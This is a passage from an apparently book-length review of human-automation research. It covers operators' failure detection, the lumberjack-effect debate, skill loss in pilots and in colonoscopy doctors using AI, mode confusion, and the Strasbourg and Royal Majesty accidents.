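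After an accident the two can be hard to tell apart, because both lead to a slow or clumsy takeover. Experimenters separate them by timing. People don't forget how to fly in an hour, so if they do worse after an hour of automation than after an hour of manual control, lost skill is not the reason. To measure lost skill, researchers have to find long-term users of automation and test them without it.

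### Who notices a fault first

In the 1970s, engineers disagreed about whether a person at the controls notices a fault sooner than a person watching an autopilot. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, saw good arguments on both sides. A person at the controls knows what they have just done, so they have a clearer expectation of what should happen next. They also feel their hand working harder when the machine changes. A person who only watches has more attention to spare and doesn't hide the fault by correcting for it without noticing, as someone steering may.

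The five participants were student pilots. Depending on the condition, each used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do so. The experimenters adjusted the autopilot until its errors were about as large as the student's own. At random moments the computer simulated a failure by switching the stick from mainly setting the cursor's speed to mainly setting its acceleration, which is harder to manage. The student had six seconds to pull a trigger before the computer restored the normal response. Each student faced about 30 of these failures in each of six conditions, some of which added a second tracking task for the other hand.

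All five students responded sooner when they were steering, but they also missed more failures. With no second task, they caught on average about 48% of the failures when steering and 69% when watching, though they raised slightly more false alarms when watching. Wickens and Kessel combined hits and false alarms into one accuracy score, which was only slightly higher for watching, and only for three of the five students. The researchers judged steering better overall because the gain in speed was large and consistent. That judgement suits an aircraft close to the ground, but where a fault takes an hour to do damage, a slower operator who misses fewer failures would be preferable.

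Their later work was more favourable to manual control. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), 18 people detected changes faster and more accurately when they controlled the system than when they only watched it. People who had first learned the task by steering were also better at detecting failures when they later only watched, and they relied on different cues from people who had only ever watched. Practice at watching did not help people who later steered. This is the most direct test of Bainbridge's suspicion that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, though it used only a small task.

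Wickens and Kessel had attributed people's advantage in detecting failures while steering to what they felt through the hand. Gawron's (2019) review of this research, *Is Something Wrong?*, reports that when they tested this by giving people a stick with no resistance, detection did not suffer. In another of their experiments, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were watching but not when they were steering, while a second tracking task made them worse when they were steering but not when they were watching. This suggests that detecting failures while watching uses the same mental capacity as arithmetic. If that holds outside the laboratory, operators who spend the time freed by automation on planning or paperwork are using the mental capacity they need to detect a fault.

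Researchers who used more realistic tasks found the reverse. Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling both axes of movement, one or neither. By Gawron's account, the pilots took longer to detect failures in an axis they were flying by hand, and they missed failures only in hand-flown axes. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that being in control helps a person detect a failure if the control task gives clues to it and leaves the person enough capacity to use them, and otherwise only adds work. His suggestion fits both sets of results, since landing blind in gusting wind is harder than following one target. But the experiments also used different kinds of failure, so workload may not fully explain the difference.

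Operators notice some kinds of automation failure much more reliably than others. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots on final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped responding, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly drifted off. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice the unresponsive autopilot and 7.2 seconds to notice the drift. An autopilot that stops working in calm air leaves the aircraft roughly where it was, at least for a while, so the pilot has nothing to see.

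### The navigation experiment

An operator who detects a failure still has to decide what to do. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied that decision in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. In the five conditions, the program gave no help, offered advice, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or made every decision itself.

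The program then failed, leaving the participants to decide on their own. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to make their first decisions than those who had been deciding by themselves. Delays were generally smaller at intermediate levels of automation. The experimenters also asked questions about the trip to measure situation awareness. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions, and both became worse as the program took on more of the task.

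Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes. The session was too short for people to lose much skill. Inattention also seemed unlikely, because participants who had used the program could report basic facts about the trip about as well as those who had worked without it, though they understood less of what the facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. On this account, people who must choose a route have to work out how the facts bear on it, while people who watch a program choose can take in the same facts without doing so. They reached this explanation largely by elimination and did not observe the processing itself.

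An experiment by José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier, also in Gawron's review, provides a different kind of evidence for this. Thirty maritime students diagnosed faults on a simulated ship with one of two computer aids. One aid asked them to enter readings from the affected subsystems before it gave its diagnosis, and the other produced the diagnosis automatically. Both aids gave the same advice, but students with the automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed both aids, the students who had entered the readings diagnosed the remaining faults more systematically. Entering the readings had apparently made them follow the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

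### Combining eighteen experiments

If passivity is the cause, people should perform worse after a failure when the machine had been doing more of the task. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains that under this effect, more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails.

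The experiments ranged from air traffic control to process plants and measured different things in different units, and few reported how large their effects were. The team therefore used only rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, with conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau:

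$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{n_x\, n_y}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one has the higher result, and $D$ is the number in which it has the lower one. $n_x$ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and $n_y$ is the number that differ in result. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest and equally well with the other two. Then $C = 2$, $D = 0$, $n_x = 3$ and $n_y = 2$, so tau is $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or about 0.82. A tau of 1 means that results rise with every increase in automation, and −1 means that they fall with every increase. If a measure did not differ between conditions, the team set tau to zero.

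The averages across experiments were as follows.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

All four averages go in the predicted direction, but workload missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The evidence is much stronger for the benefit while the automation worked than for the costs. The team used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction as evidence and so halve the p-value. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the p-values for performance after failure and for awareness would rise to about .06 and .10, and only the benefit would remain significant. The evidence on workload is weaker than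 the table suggests, because the printed test statistic corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, not .056.

The individual experiments also disagreed. With more automation, awareness fell in five, did not change in four and rose in two. Workload fell in six, did not change in four and rose sharply in two. Both awareness and workload rose in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, although Endsley's earlier navigation experiment had found that awareness fell with automation.

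Because the analysis uses rankings, a small experiment that misses a real effect enters the average as zero, so the true relationships may be stronger than these averages. A tau of −.337 also does not measure how much worse people perform, because a delay of half a second and a delay of a minute count the same if both are statistically significant.

### Where the cost may begin

It would help designers to know whether the loss builds up gradually or begins at a particular point. Onnasch and colleagues suspected that it begins at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the water-tank example, that boundary lies between predicting when the tank will run dry and recommending the standby valve.

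Six experiments compared systems on both sides of this line. Across them, the average correlation with performance while the automation worked rose from .51 to .68, and the correlation with performance after a failure went from −.34 to −.90. The team explained this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. An operator who chooses the action has to think through the state of the process and will remember it if the automation fails.

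The figure of −.90 deserves caution. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the same Berlin group, which included two of the meta-analysts. The meta-analysts also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, and they found no comparable effects when they tried other explanations, such as participants' experience, the number of tasks or the design of the display.

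One experiment on a combat flying task is consistent with the idea that leaving people a decision helps. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), the computer found and identified the target in both automated conditions. The pilot made the final decision to release the weapon under partial automation, and the computer made it under full automation. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the decision. This result concerns attention while the automation was working, so it doesn't show whether people would take over better after a failure.

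Earlier researchers, including Endsley and Kiris, had recommended a medium level of automation as the best compromise. Onnasch and colleagues found no level that brought the benefits without the drawbacks. They gave the narrower advice that people who must be able to resume a task by hand should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. Following this advice reduces everyday performance somewhat.

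### The nuclear control-room experiment

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments tested experts in a realistic simulation of their own work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures using a computerised system with four degrees of automation. At the lowest degree, the system left all the steps to the crew, and at each higher degree it did more of them itself.

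Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to isolate it by closing another valve in the same line. The simulator then added a disturbance, such as a leak or a failed cooling pump, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. These events brought the relief valves back into use, so the crew had to deal with the stuck one again while much else was going on. Each crew went through four versions, one with each degree of automation.

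More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the stuck valve or reduce their workload, and their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, but in the simulator a valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage plant faults might well make them better at it, however much it does for them, as long as the system itself doesn't fail.

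To measure awareness, the experimenters had asked operators after each scenario to rate the importance of eight plant measurements, then compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They also argued that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the opinions of the operators, who had reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

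The objection about sample size is serious. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is nearly 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A study this small could easily miss smaller effects that could still matter in a nuclear plant.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They conceded that the original comparison may have had somewhat low statistical power, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. By their calculation this raised the power to 94%, and they still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or crew performance (p = .70). This answers the objection about power reasonably well, though the 94% figure assumes an effect of a certain size, and the added data cannot rule out a smaller one. They also noted that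 their critics had been less strict in the meta-analysis, which counted some operator errors as indirect evidence of poor awareness.

The reanalysis could not resolve the objection about what failed, because it used the same kind of failure. The two sides were left arguing about what counts as an automation failure.

### What counts as a failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experimenters almost always test one kind of failure, in which the automation suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. The three aviation accidents and incidents they reviewed were different. In some of them, the automation worked as designed, but a sensor had given it false data. Their wider definition of automation failure also includes a stuck valve that prevents an automatic procedure from continuing. The paper drew 15 commentaries in the same journal.

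Several commentators agreed with them. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, observe that operators care about what the automation does for them, so they see any loss of its support as a failure, whichever component is to blame. Even a prominent defender of the lumberjack effect accepted that the stuck valve was typical of many real failures. Others wanted to go further. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that it makes little sense to study one operator and one machine in isolation when real plants and aircraft have several of each. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the concept's limits as people draw system boundaries more widely.

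A wider definition helps only if people respond differently to different kinds of failure, and some critics saw no evidence that they do. Cooke describes an experiment that provides a little evidence. Teams of three controlled a simulated drone that took reconnaissance photographs. Each team had two participants and a third member who worked for the experimenters, but whom the participants believed to be an artificial agent. When a display failed, the participants worked around the problem by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed agent misunderstood them, they kept repeating the request, and often gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph. Some thought the mistake must be their own, since they were new to the task and expected the agent to know better.

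The defenders otherwise kept to their position in 2024. They argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments without it prove little, and that it should be weaker when people have no competing tasks or can see clearly what the automation is doing. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that their crews had plenty of competing work and that the published model makes general predictions without such conditions. If the model holds only under certain conditions, they argued, its supporters should add those conditions to it and test them. This seems fair. A probabilistic claim is legitimate, but no experiment can count against it unless its supporters specify when the effect is likely.

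Both sides also draw different conclusions from the same experiments. In one, 20 experienced air traffic controllers used software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. When the software worked, they did better with it than without it (p = .01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than controllers working by hand, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .14). Jamieson and Skraaning count this as a failure to find the effect, and the defenders count it as a trend in the predicted direction, but a p-value of .14 doesn't firmly support either reading.

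The defenders' other main argument comes from accidents. One defender classified 58% of a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving poor awareness or operators who were out of the loop. This is good evidence that the problem occurs among trained professionals, but it cannot show that more automation makes the problem more frequent, because the list leaves out all the flights on which crews noticed a failure and dealt with it, and the accidents that automation prevented.

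The dispute was unresolved at the end of 2024. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained that nobody had shown a reliable relationship between the degree of automation and human performance in realistic work. They were already testing nuclear crews on a wider range of failures than the sudden, unexplained breakdowns normally used, and nobody in the exchange defended testing only those breakdowns. The laboratory results give designers reason to expect some difficulty when automation that has been choosing the actions suddenly stops working, particularly for people with little experience. The results are not precise enough to predict how much harder a takeover will be for an experienced crew.

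### What airline pilots forget

None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to lose a skill. Airline pilots are a natural group to study for such a loss, since many learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising an autopilot. In 2014, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*.

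In one condition, the automation flew the aircraft. In another, the pilots flew by hand with the cockpit's guidance. In the third, they flew by hand from the basic instruments, without the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error, which, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, meant a significant deviation in speed, altitude or course. They also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

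*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, they made frequent and significant mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position and deciding which navigation step came next. They also had difficulty recognising instrument failures.

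Bainbridge had expected the sense of how strongly and how quickly to respond by hand to be among the first skills to fade, but in these pilots it lasted better than the mental skills. One likely reason is that pilots practise manual control thousands of times before becoming supervisors, and people generally retain well-practised movements for years. Automation may also affect the two kinds of skill differently. A pilot who steers for a few minutes on each flight keeps practising manual control, but the map display and the flight computer work out the position on nearly every flight, even while the pilot is flying by hand. More hand-flying with the map switched on would therefore mostly exercise the manual skill that these pilots had retained.

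Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who more often thought about unrelated matters while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. They suggest that pilots' thinking skills depend on how actively they follow the automation. If so, the two losses are connected, because a pilot who loses track of the situation during a flight also misses a chance to practise keeping track of it. But the relationship could run the other way, since pilots who are weak at navigation may find it harder to stay engaged.

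A more basic limit of the experiment is that the researchers tested each pilot only once, after years of using automation, and had no record of how well the pilot had navigated when new to the job. Some may never have been good at it. A firm measure of skill loss would require testing the same pilots before and after a long period of automation, or comparing them with similar pilots who had kept doing the work themselves.

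### Doctors who got used to AI

Recent evidence from medicine comes closer to a before-and-after test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now analyse the video and draw a box round anything suspicious. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

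*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

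| Period and method | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop reflects missed growths, they overlooked an adenoma in roughly one more patient in every 17. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before.

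Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times, and the study's design allows other explanations. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 after it. The heavier workload may have made doctors more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

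The last row of the table also calls for caution. Doctors with the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises the detection rate. It may have raised the rate here too, but from a lower starting point, if the doctors' own searching had become worse. A heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would produce the same figures.

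Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, wrote in an accompanying comment that the results should temper enthusiasm for adopting the technology quickly. His caution is a reasonable response to an early warning, but the study does not establish that the doctors lost any ability. They may have grown used to waiting for the software to display a box and searched less patiently on days without it. Such a habit would harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it might disappear after a few weeks without the software, or as soon as somebody pointed it out.

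Retesting the same doctors after a period without AI would help distinguish the two. To find out whether the software was responsible at all, researchers would need to assign some doctors to use it and others to work without it for several months, then have both groups examine patients unaided.

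## Automation surprises and mode confusion

Even a practised operator who is paying attention will do the wrong thing if they mistake what the automation is doing. Many such mistakes concern its mode, the state that determines what effect an input has. A mode error is an action that would have been right in the mode the operator assumed but is wrong in the actual one. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a remote control that works both a television and a video recorder. Someone presses "VCR" to start a film, the phone rings, and pressing "mute" does nothing, because that button works only in television mode. The remote looks the same in both modes, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

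An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or does not do what the operator expected. In aircraft it often starts with a mode change that the displays do not show clearly, and the crew carries on as if the old mode were still active. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews generally discover the discrepancy from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For instance, they notice that the aircraft has flown through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they have lost some of the time they need to correct the problem.

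Pilots command many mode changes, but the automation makes some on its own. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb, the autopilot abandons the selected climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe. Other mode changes are side effects of an action the pilot took for another purpose. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe one that contributed to the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. The aircraft had an "open descent" mode, in which the engines idled and it kept up its speed by descending, without levelling off at the altitudes the crew had programmed. Pilots could select this mode directly, but it also came on if they dialled in a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot at Bangalore did so, probably without knowing how close the aircraft was to that target,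 and so had no reason to check for a new mode. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

### A cruise control with five states

The same thing can happen with much simpler equipment. One rainy night Asaf Degani was driving on a highway in slow traffic and set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was on. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down before a bend into a busy intersection. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control made it accelerate. Degani lost control as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

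Andre and Degani describe the car and driver together as a machine with five states.

| State | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | What happens if the driver's foot comes off the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | The car slows down |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | The car slows down |
| 3 | On, 40 mph stored, driver has braked | Driver | The car slows down |
| 4 | Engaged at 40 mph, driver going faster | Driver, for now | The car slows to 40 mph and enters state 5 |
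| 5 | Active at 40 mph | Cruise control | The foot is already off |

The effect of the "resume" button also depends on the state. In state 3 it returns the car to 40 mph, but in state 2 there is no stored speed.

Degani's error came from confusing states 2 and 4. The switches are in the same position in both, and his car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. In general, two states $s$ and $s'$ invite a mode error if, for some action $a$,

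$$d(s) = d(s') \quad \text{and} \quad b(s,a) \neq b(s',a)$$

where $d$ is what the operator can see and $b$ is what the machine does after the action. Here the action is lifting a foot. A driver who understood the system perfectly but did not remember the last ten miles could not have told from the controls what the car would do. Andre and Degani argue that the display should supply this information, so that nobody has to rely on memory.

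### Comparing the machine with the driver's model

A designer can find this trap before anyone drives the car by writing down the driver's simplified picture of the system as a second state machine, putting both machines through the same actions and looking for a point where their predictions differ. Suppose the driver's model has only two states, one in which the cruise control is holding the speed and one in which the driver is controlling it.

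| Driver's action | Actual state | Driver's model | Do the predictions match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 40 mph | 5, active | Cruise control holds 40 mph | Yes |
| Accelerates to 60 mph | 4, engaged | Driver controls the speed | Yes, while the foot stays down |
| Lifts foot, and the car slows to 40 mph | 5, active | Driver controls the speed, so the car keeps slowing | No |

After the second step, the driver's model is wrong only about what the car will do next. If the designer tested the car by asking drivers at 60 mph whether they or the car was controlling the speed, all of them would answer correctly.

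A light for the engaged state would make states 2 and 4 look different, though it would help only drivers who looked at it. The designer could instead make the cruise control switch off whenever the driver overrides it, which would fit the two-state model exactly. But a driver who speeds up for ten seconds to overtake may expect the car to return to 40, and it would now keep slowing below that speed. Repeating the comparison with that driver's model would reveal this new mismatch. Drivers of partially automated cars can also be unsure which functions stay on after they brake or steer.

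Five machine states and two model states make at most ten pairs, which a person can check by hand. Ten aircraft subsystems with five modes each have almost ten million combinations, so engineers use software to search them. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review the use of formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a model of a system has a desired property. For the cruise control, the property might be that the car never starts to hold its speed when the driver's model predicts it will keep slowing.

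The proof does not cover a real driver whose model differs from the one the designer wrote down. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), some analyses leave out the operator's thinking. One was a search for all the unexpected inputs that could trigger a particular flight-guidance mode. Crow and colleagues proposed building the operator's model from questionnaires, then refining and checking it until they had the smallest model that was still safe. Accurate mental models are still hard to get from real operators. Formal checking can therefore show that a certain misunderstanding would be dangerous, but researchers have to study operators to find out whether anyone has it.

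### What experienced pilots got wrong

Sarter and Woods carried out the best-known studies of this kind around 1990, with pilots of the Boeing 737-300. This aircraft has a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from shortly after take-off to landing. Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Because so few pilots replied, the sample may over-represent those who had problems to report.

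In 28 reports, pilots described mode changes they had not commanded. Others described changes that failed to occur. One crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet and did not update the computer when air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. Once they started down, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

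Sarter and Woods then built the kinds of problems pilots had reported into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, with an instructor acting as copilot and air traffic controller. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits; the other six were finishing their training on it. An observer recorded what the pilots did, and the pilots answered questions about the automation during quiet periods and after the flight.

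Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The group did much worse when asked what the automation would do in an unusual situation. One question was how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. The other four disconnected it at once, but one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

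Only five pilots could name both main mode indications that should appear during take-off. Five knew that the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available below 2,000 feet, and three thought it depended on picking up the landing beam. The experimenters also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode after the aircraft has locked on to that beam, which a pilot might have to do immediately to avoid a collision. Three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none. Others suggested methods that do not work, though Sarter and Woods give their number as seven in one place and 14 in another.

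When the experimenters switched off the signal that guides the descent, its indications disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at it. Earlier experiments had found the same difficulty in noticing when an autopilot stopped responding without any visible effect.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But many gaps in knowledge were about as common in both groups. One pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work for years with a few familiar modes and never meet the situations that would reveal what they do not know.

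Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to be difficult, so their results do not show how often such errors occur in service. Several results also come from what pilots said they would do. In a real aborted take-off, a pilot with a hand on the throttles might feel them advance and hold them back, as two participants said they would.

### Explaining five unexpected events

*Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, 2017) later tested whether pilots could explain surprises after the fact, without time pressure. The researchers gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire describing events in which the automation worked as designed but did something unexpected. Of the 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable, all explained the take-off event, and half explained each of the others.

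| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam marking the runway's centre line, then turned back towards it | It approached too sharply to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot was already levelling off at the earlier target and did not respond to the new one | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot holds the runway track up to a certain height | 48% |
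| Did not join the approach to a new runway | Changing the runway left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits in a programmed descent | The computer's plan depended on position, height and speed in ways the pilot could not see | 21% |

The study's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but in the results 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.

Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots know from flying by hand that an aircraft cannot turn very sharply on to a line, but nothing in manual flight resembles a gap in a stored route. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers presented their ranking of the events by complexity only when discussing the results. Five events are also too few to separate the effect of complexity from other differences, such as how often pilots meet each situation.

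The researchers found no sign that rank, years of flying or flight hours predicted who could explain the events, although the captains averaged about 10,900 hours and the first officers about 2,400. The percentages may understate what pilots know about their own aircraft, because some of the events may not have applied to the types many of them were flying, and the researchers counted blank answers as wrong. Even so, thousands of hours of flying evidently do not teach pilots the automation's rules if the cockpit never shows those rules at work.

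### Strasbourg and the *Royal Majesty*

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg at night, without visual references. The crew had agreed to switch runways shortly before the approach began, according to *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The aircraft then descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate, and hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the captain had only 162 hours on this type of aircraft and the copilot 61.

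Pilots of this aircraft used the same display to set either a vertical speed or a descent angle, depending on the mode. Sarter and Woods note that the two targets looked almost the same on it. According to a widely repeated explanation, found in the encyclopaedia entry *Air Inter Flight 148*, the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33" while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where it meant 3,300 feet per minute. The figures are consistent with this, since a 3.3-degree descent at 140 knots loses about 800 feet per minute, which was the normal rate.

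The investigators could not definitively explain the steep descent, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary of their report. In the passage that Aviation Safety Network quotes, they do not rule out a failure of the autopilot's control unit but say that the design of the controls could have contributed. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed as a four-digit number.

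The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

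About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind and current. The NTSB found that the autopilot's software could not detect this change, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimate while the ship drifted off its track. The receiver had short codes for dead reckoning and for an invalid satellite position, but the central console did not make clear which source of position was in use. The autopilot also had an off-track alarm with a limit of 200 metres, but the alarm did not protect against an error in the position itself because the autopilot did not compare the receiver's estimate with an independent one.

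The crew had other clues. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* recounts that a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and that the second officer acknowledged the report but took no action. The ship also carried a second navigation receiver, which gave the correct position when the crew used it after the grounding. The NTSB listed inadequate international standards for crew training and integrated bridge design among the contributing factors.

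### How often surprises happen

Much of what people believe about automation surprises comes from disasters such as Strasbourg, the 1994 crash at Nagoya and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, instead asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about routine flights. They estimate that a pilot has about three surprises a year, which is roughly one per hundred flights at the survey's typical rate of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one led to damage.

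At that rate, 10,000 pilots would have about 30,000 surprises a year, and accident investigators would see almost none of them. This limits what accidents can show about causes. Suppose that in nine out of ten accidents involving a surprise, the crew had not noticed a change on the mode display. If crews also miss the change in nine out of ten harmless surprises, missing it does not explain why some surprises end in a crash. The difference may lie in the aircraft's height, the time available or the crew's response. Hindsight adds to the problem. Woods and Sarter observe that people who know the outcome tend to ask how a crew could have missed the critical information, although it did not stand out as critical at the time.

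In surveys, pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, would have reported no surprise an hour before the grounding because they had not yet noticed a problem. The Dutch pilots also volunteered, and those who found automation troublesome may have been more willing to reply.

De Boer and Hurts found more surprises among pilots with less flying experience. This is compatible with the finding that experience did not help pilots explain such events. Experienced pilots may avoid surprises by sticking to modes they know, or may stop being surprised by behaviour they have seen before, without learning why it happens.

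### Inattention or an ordinary misunderstanding

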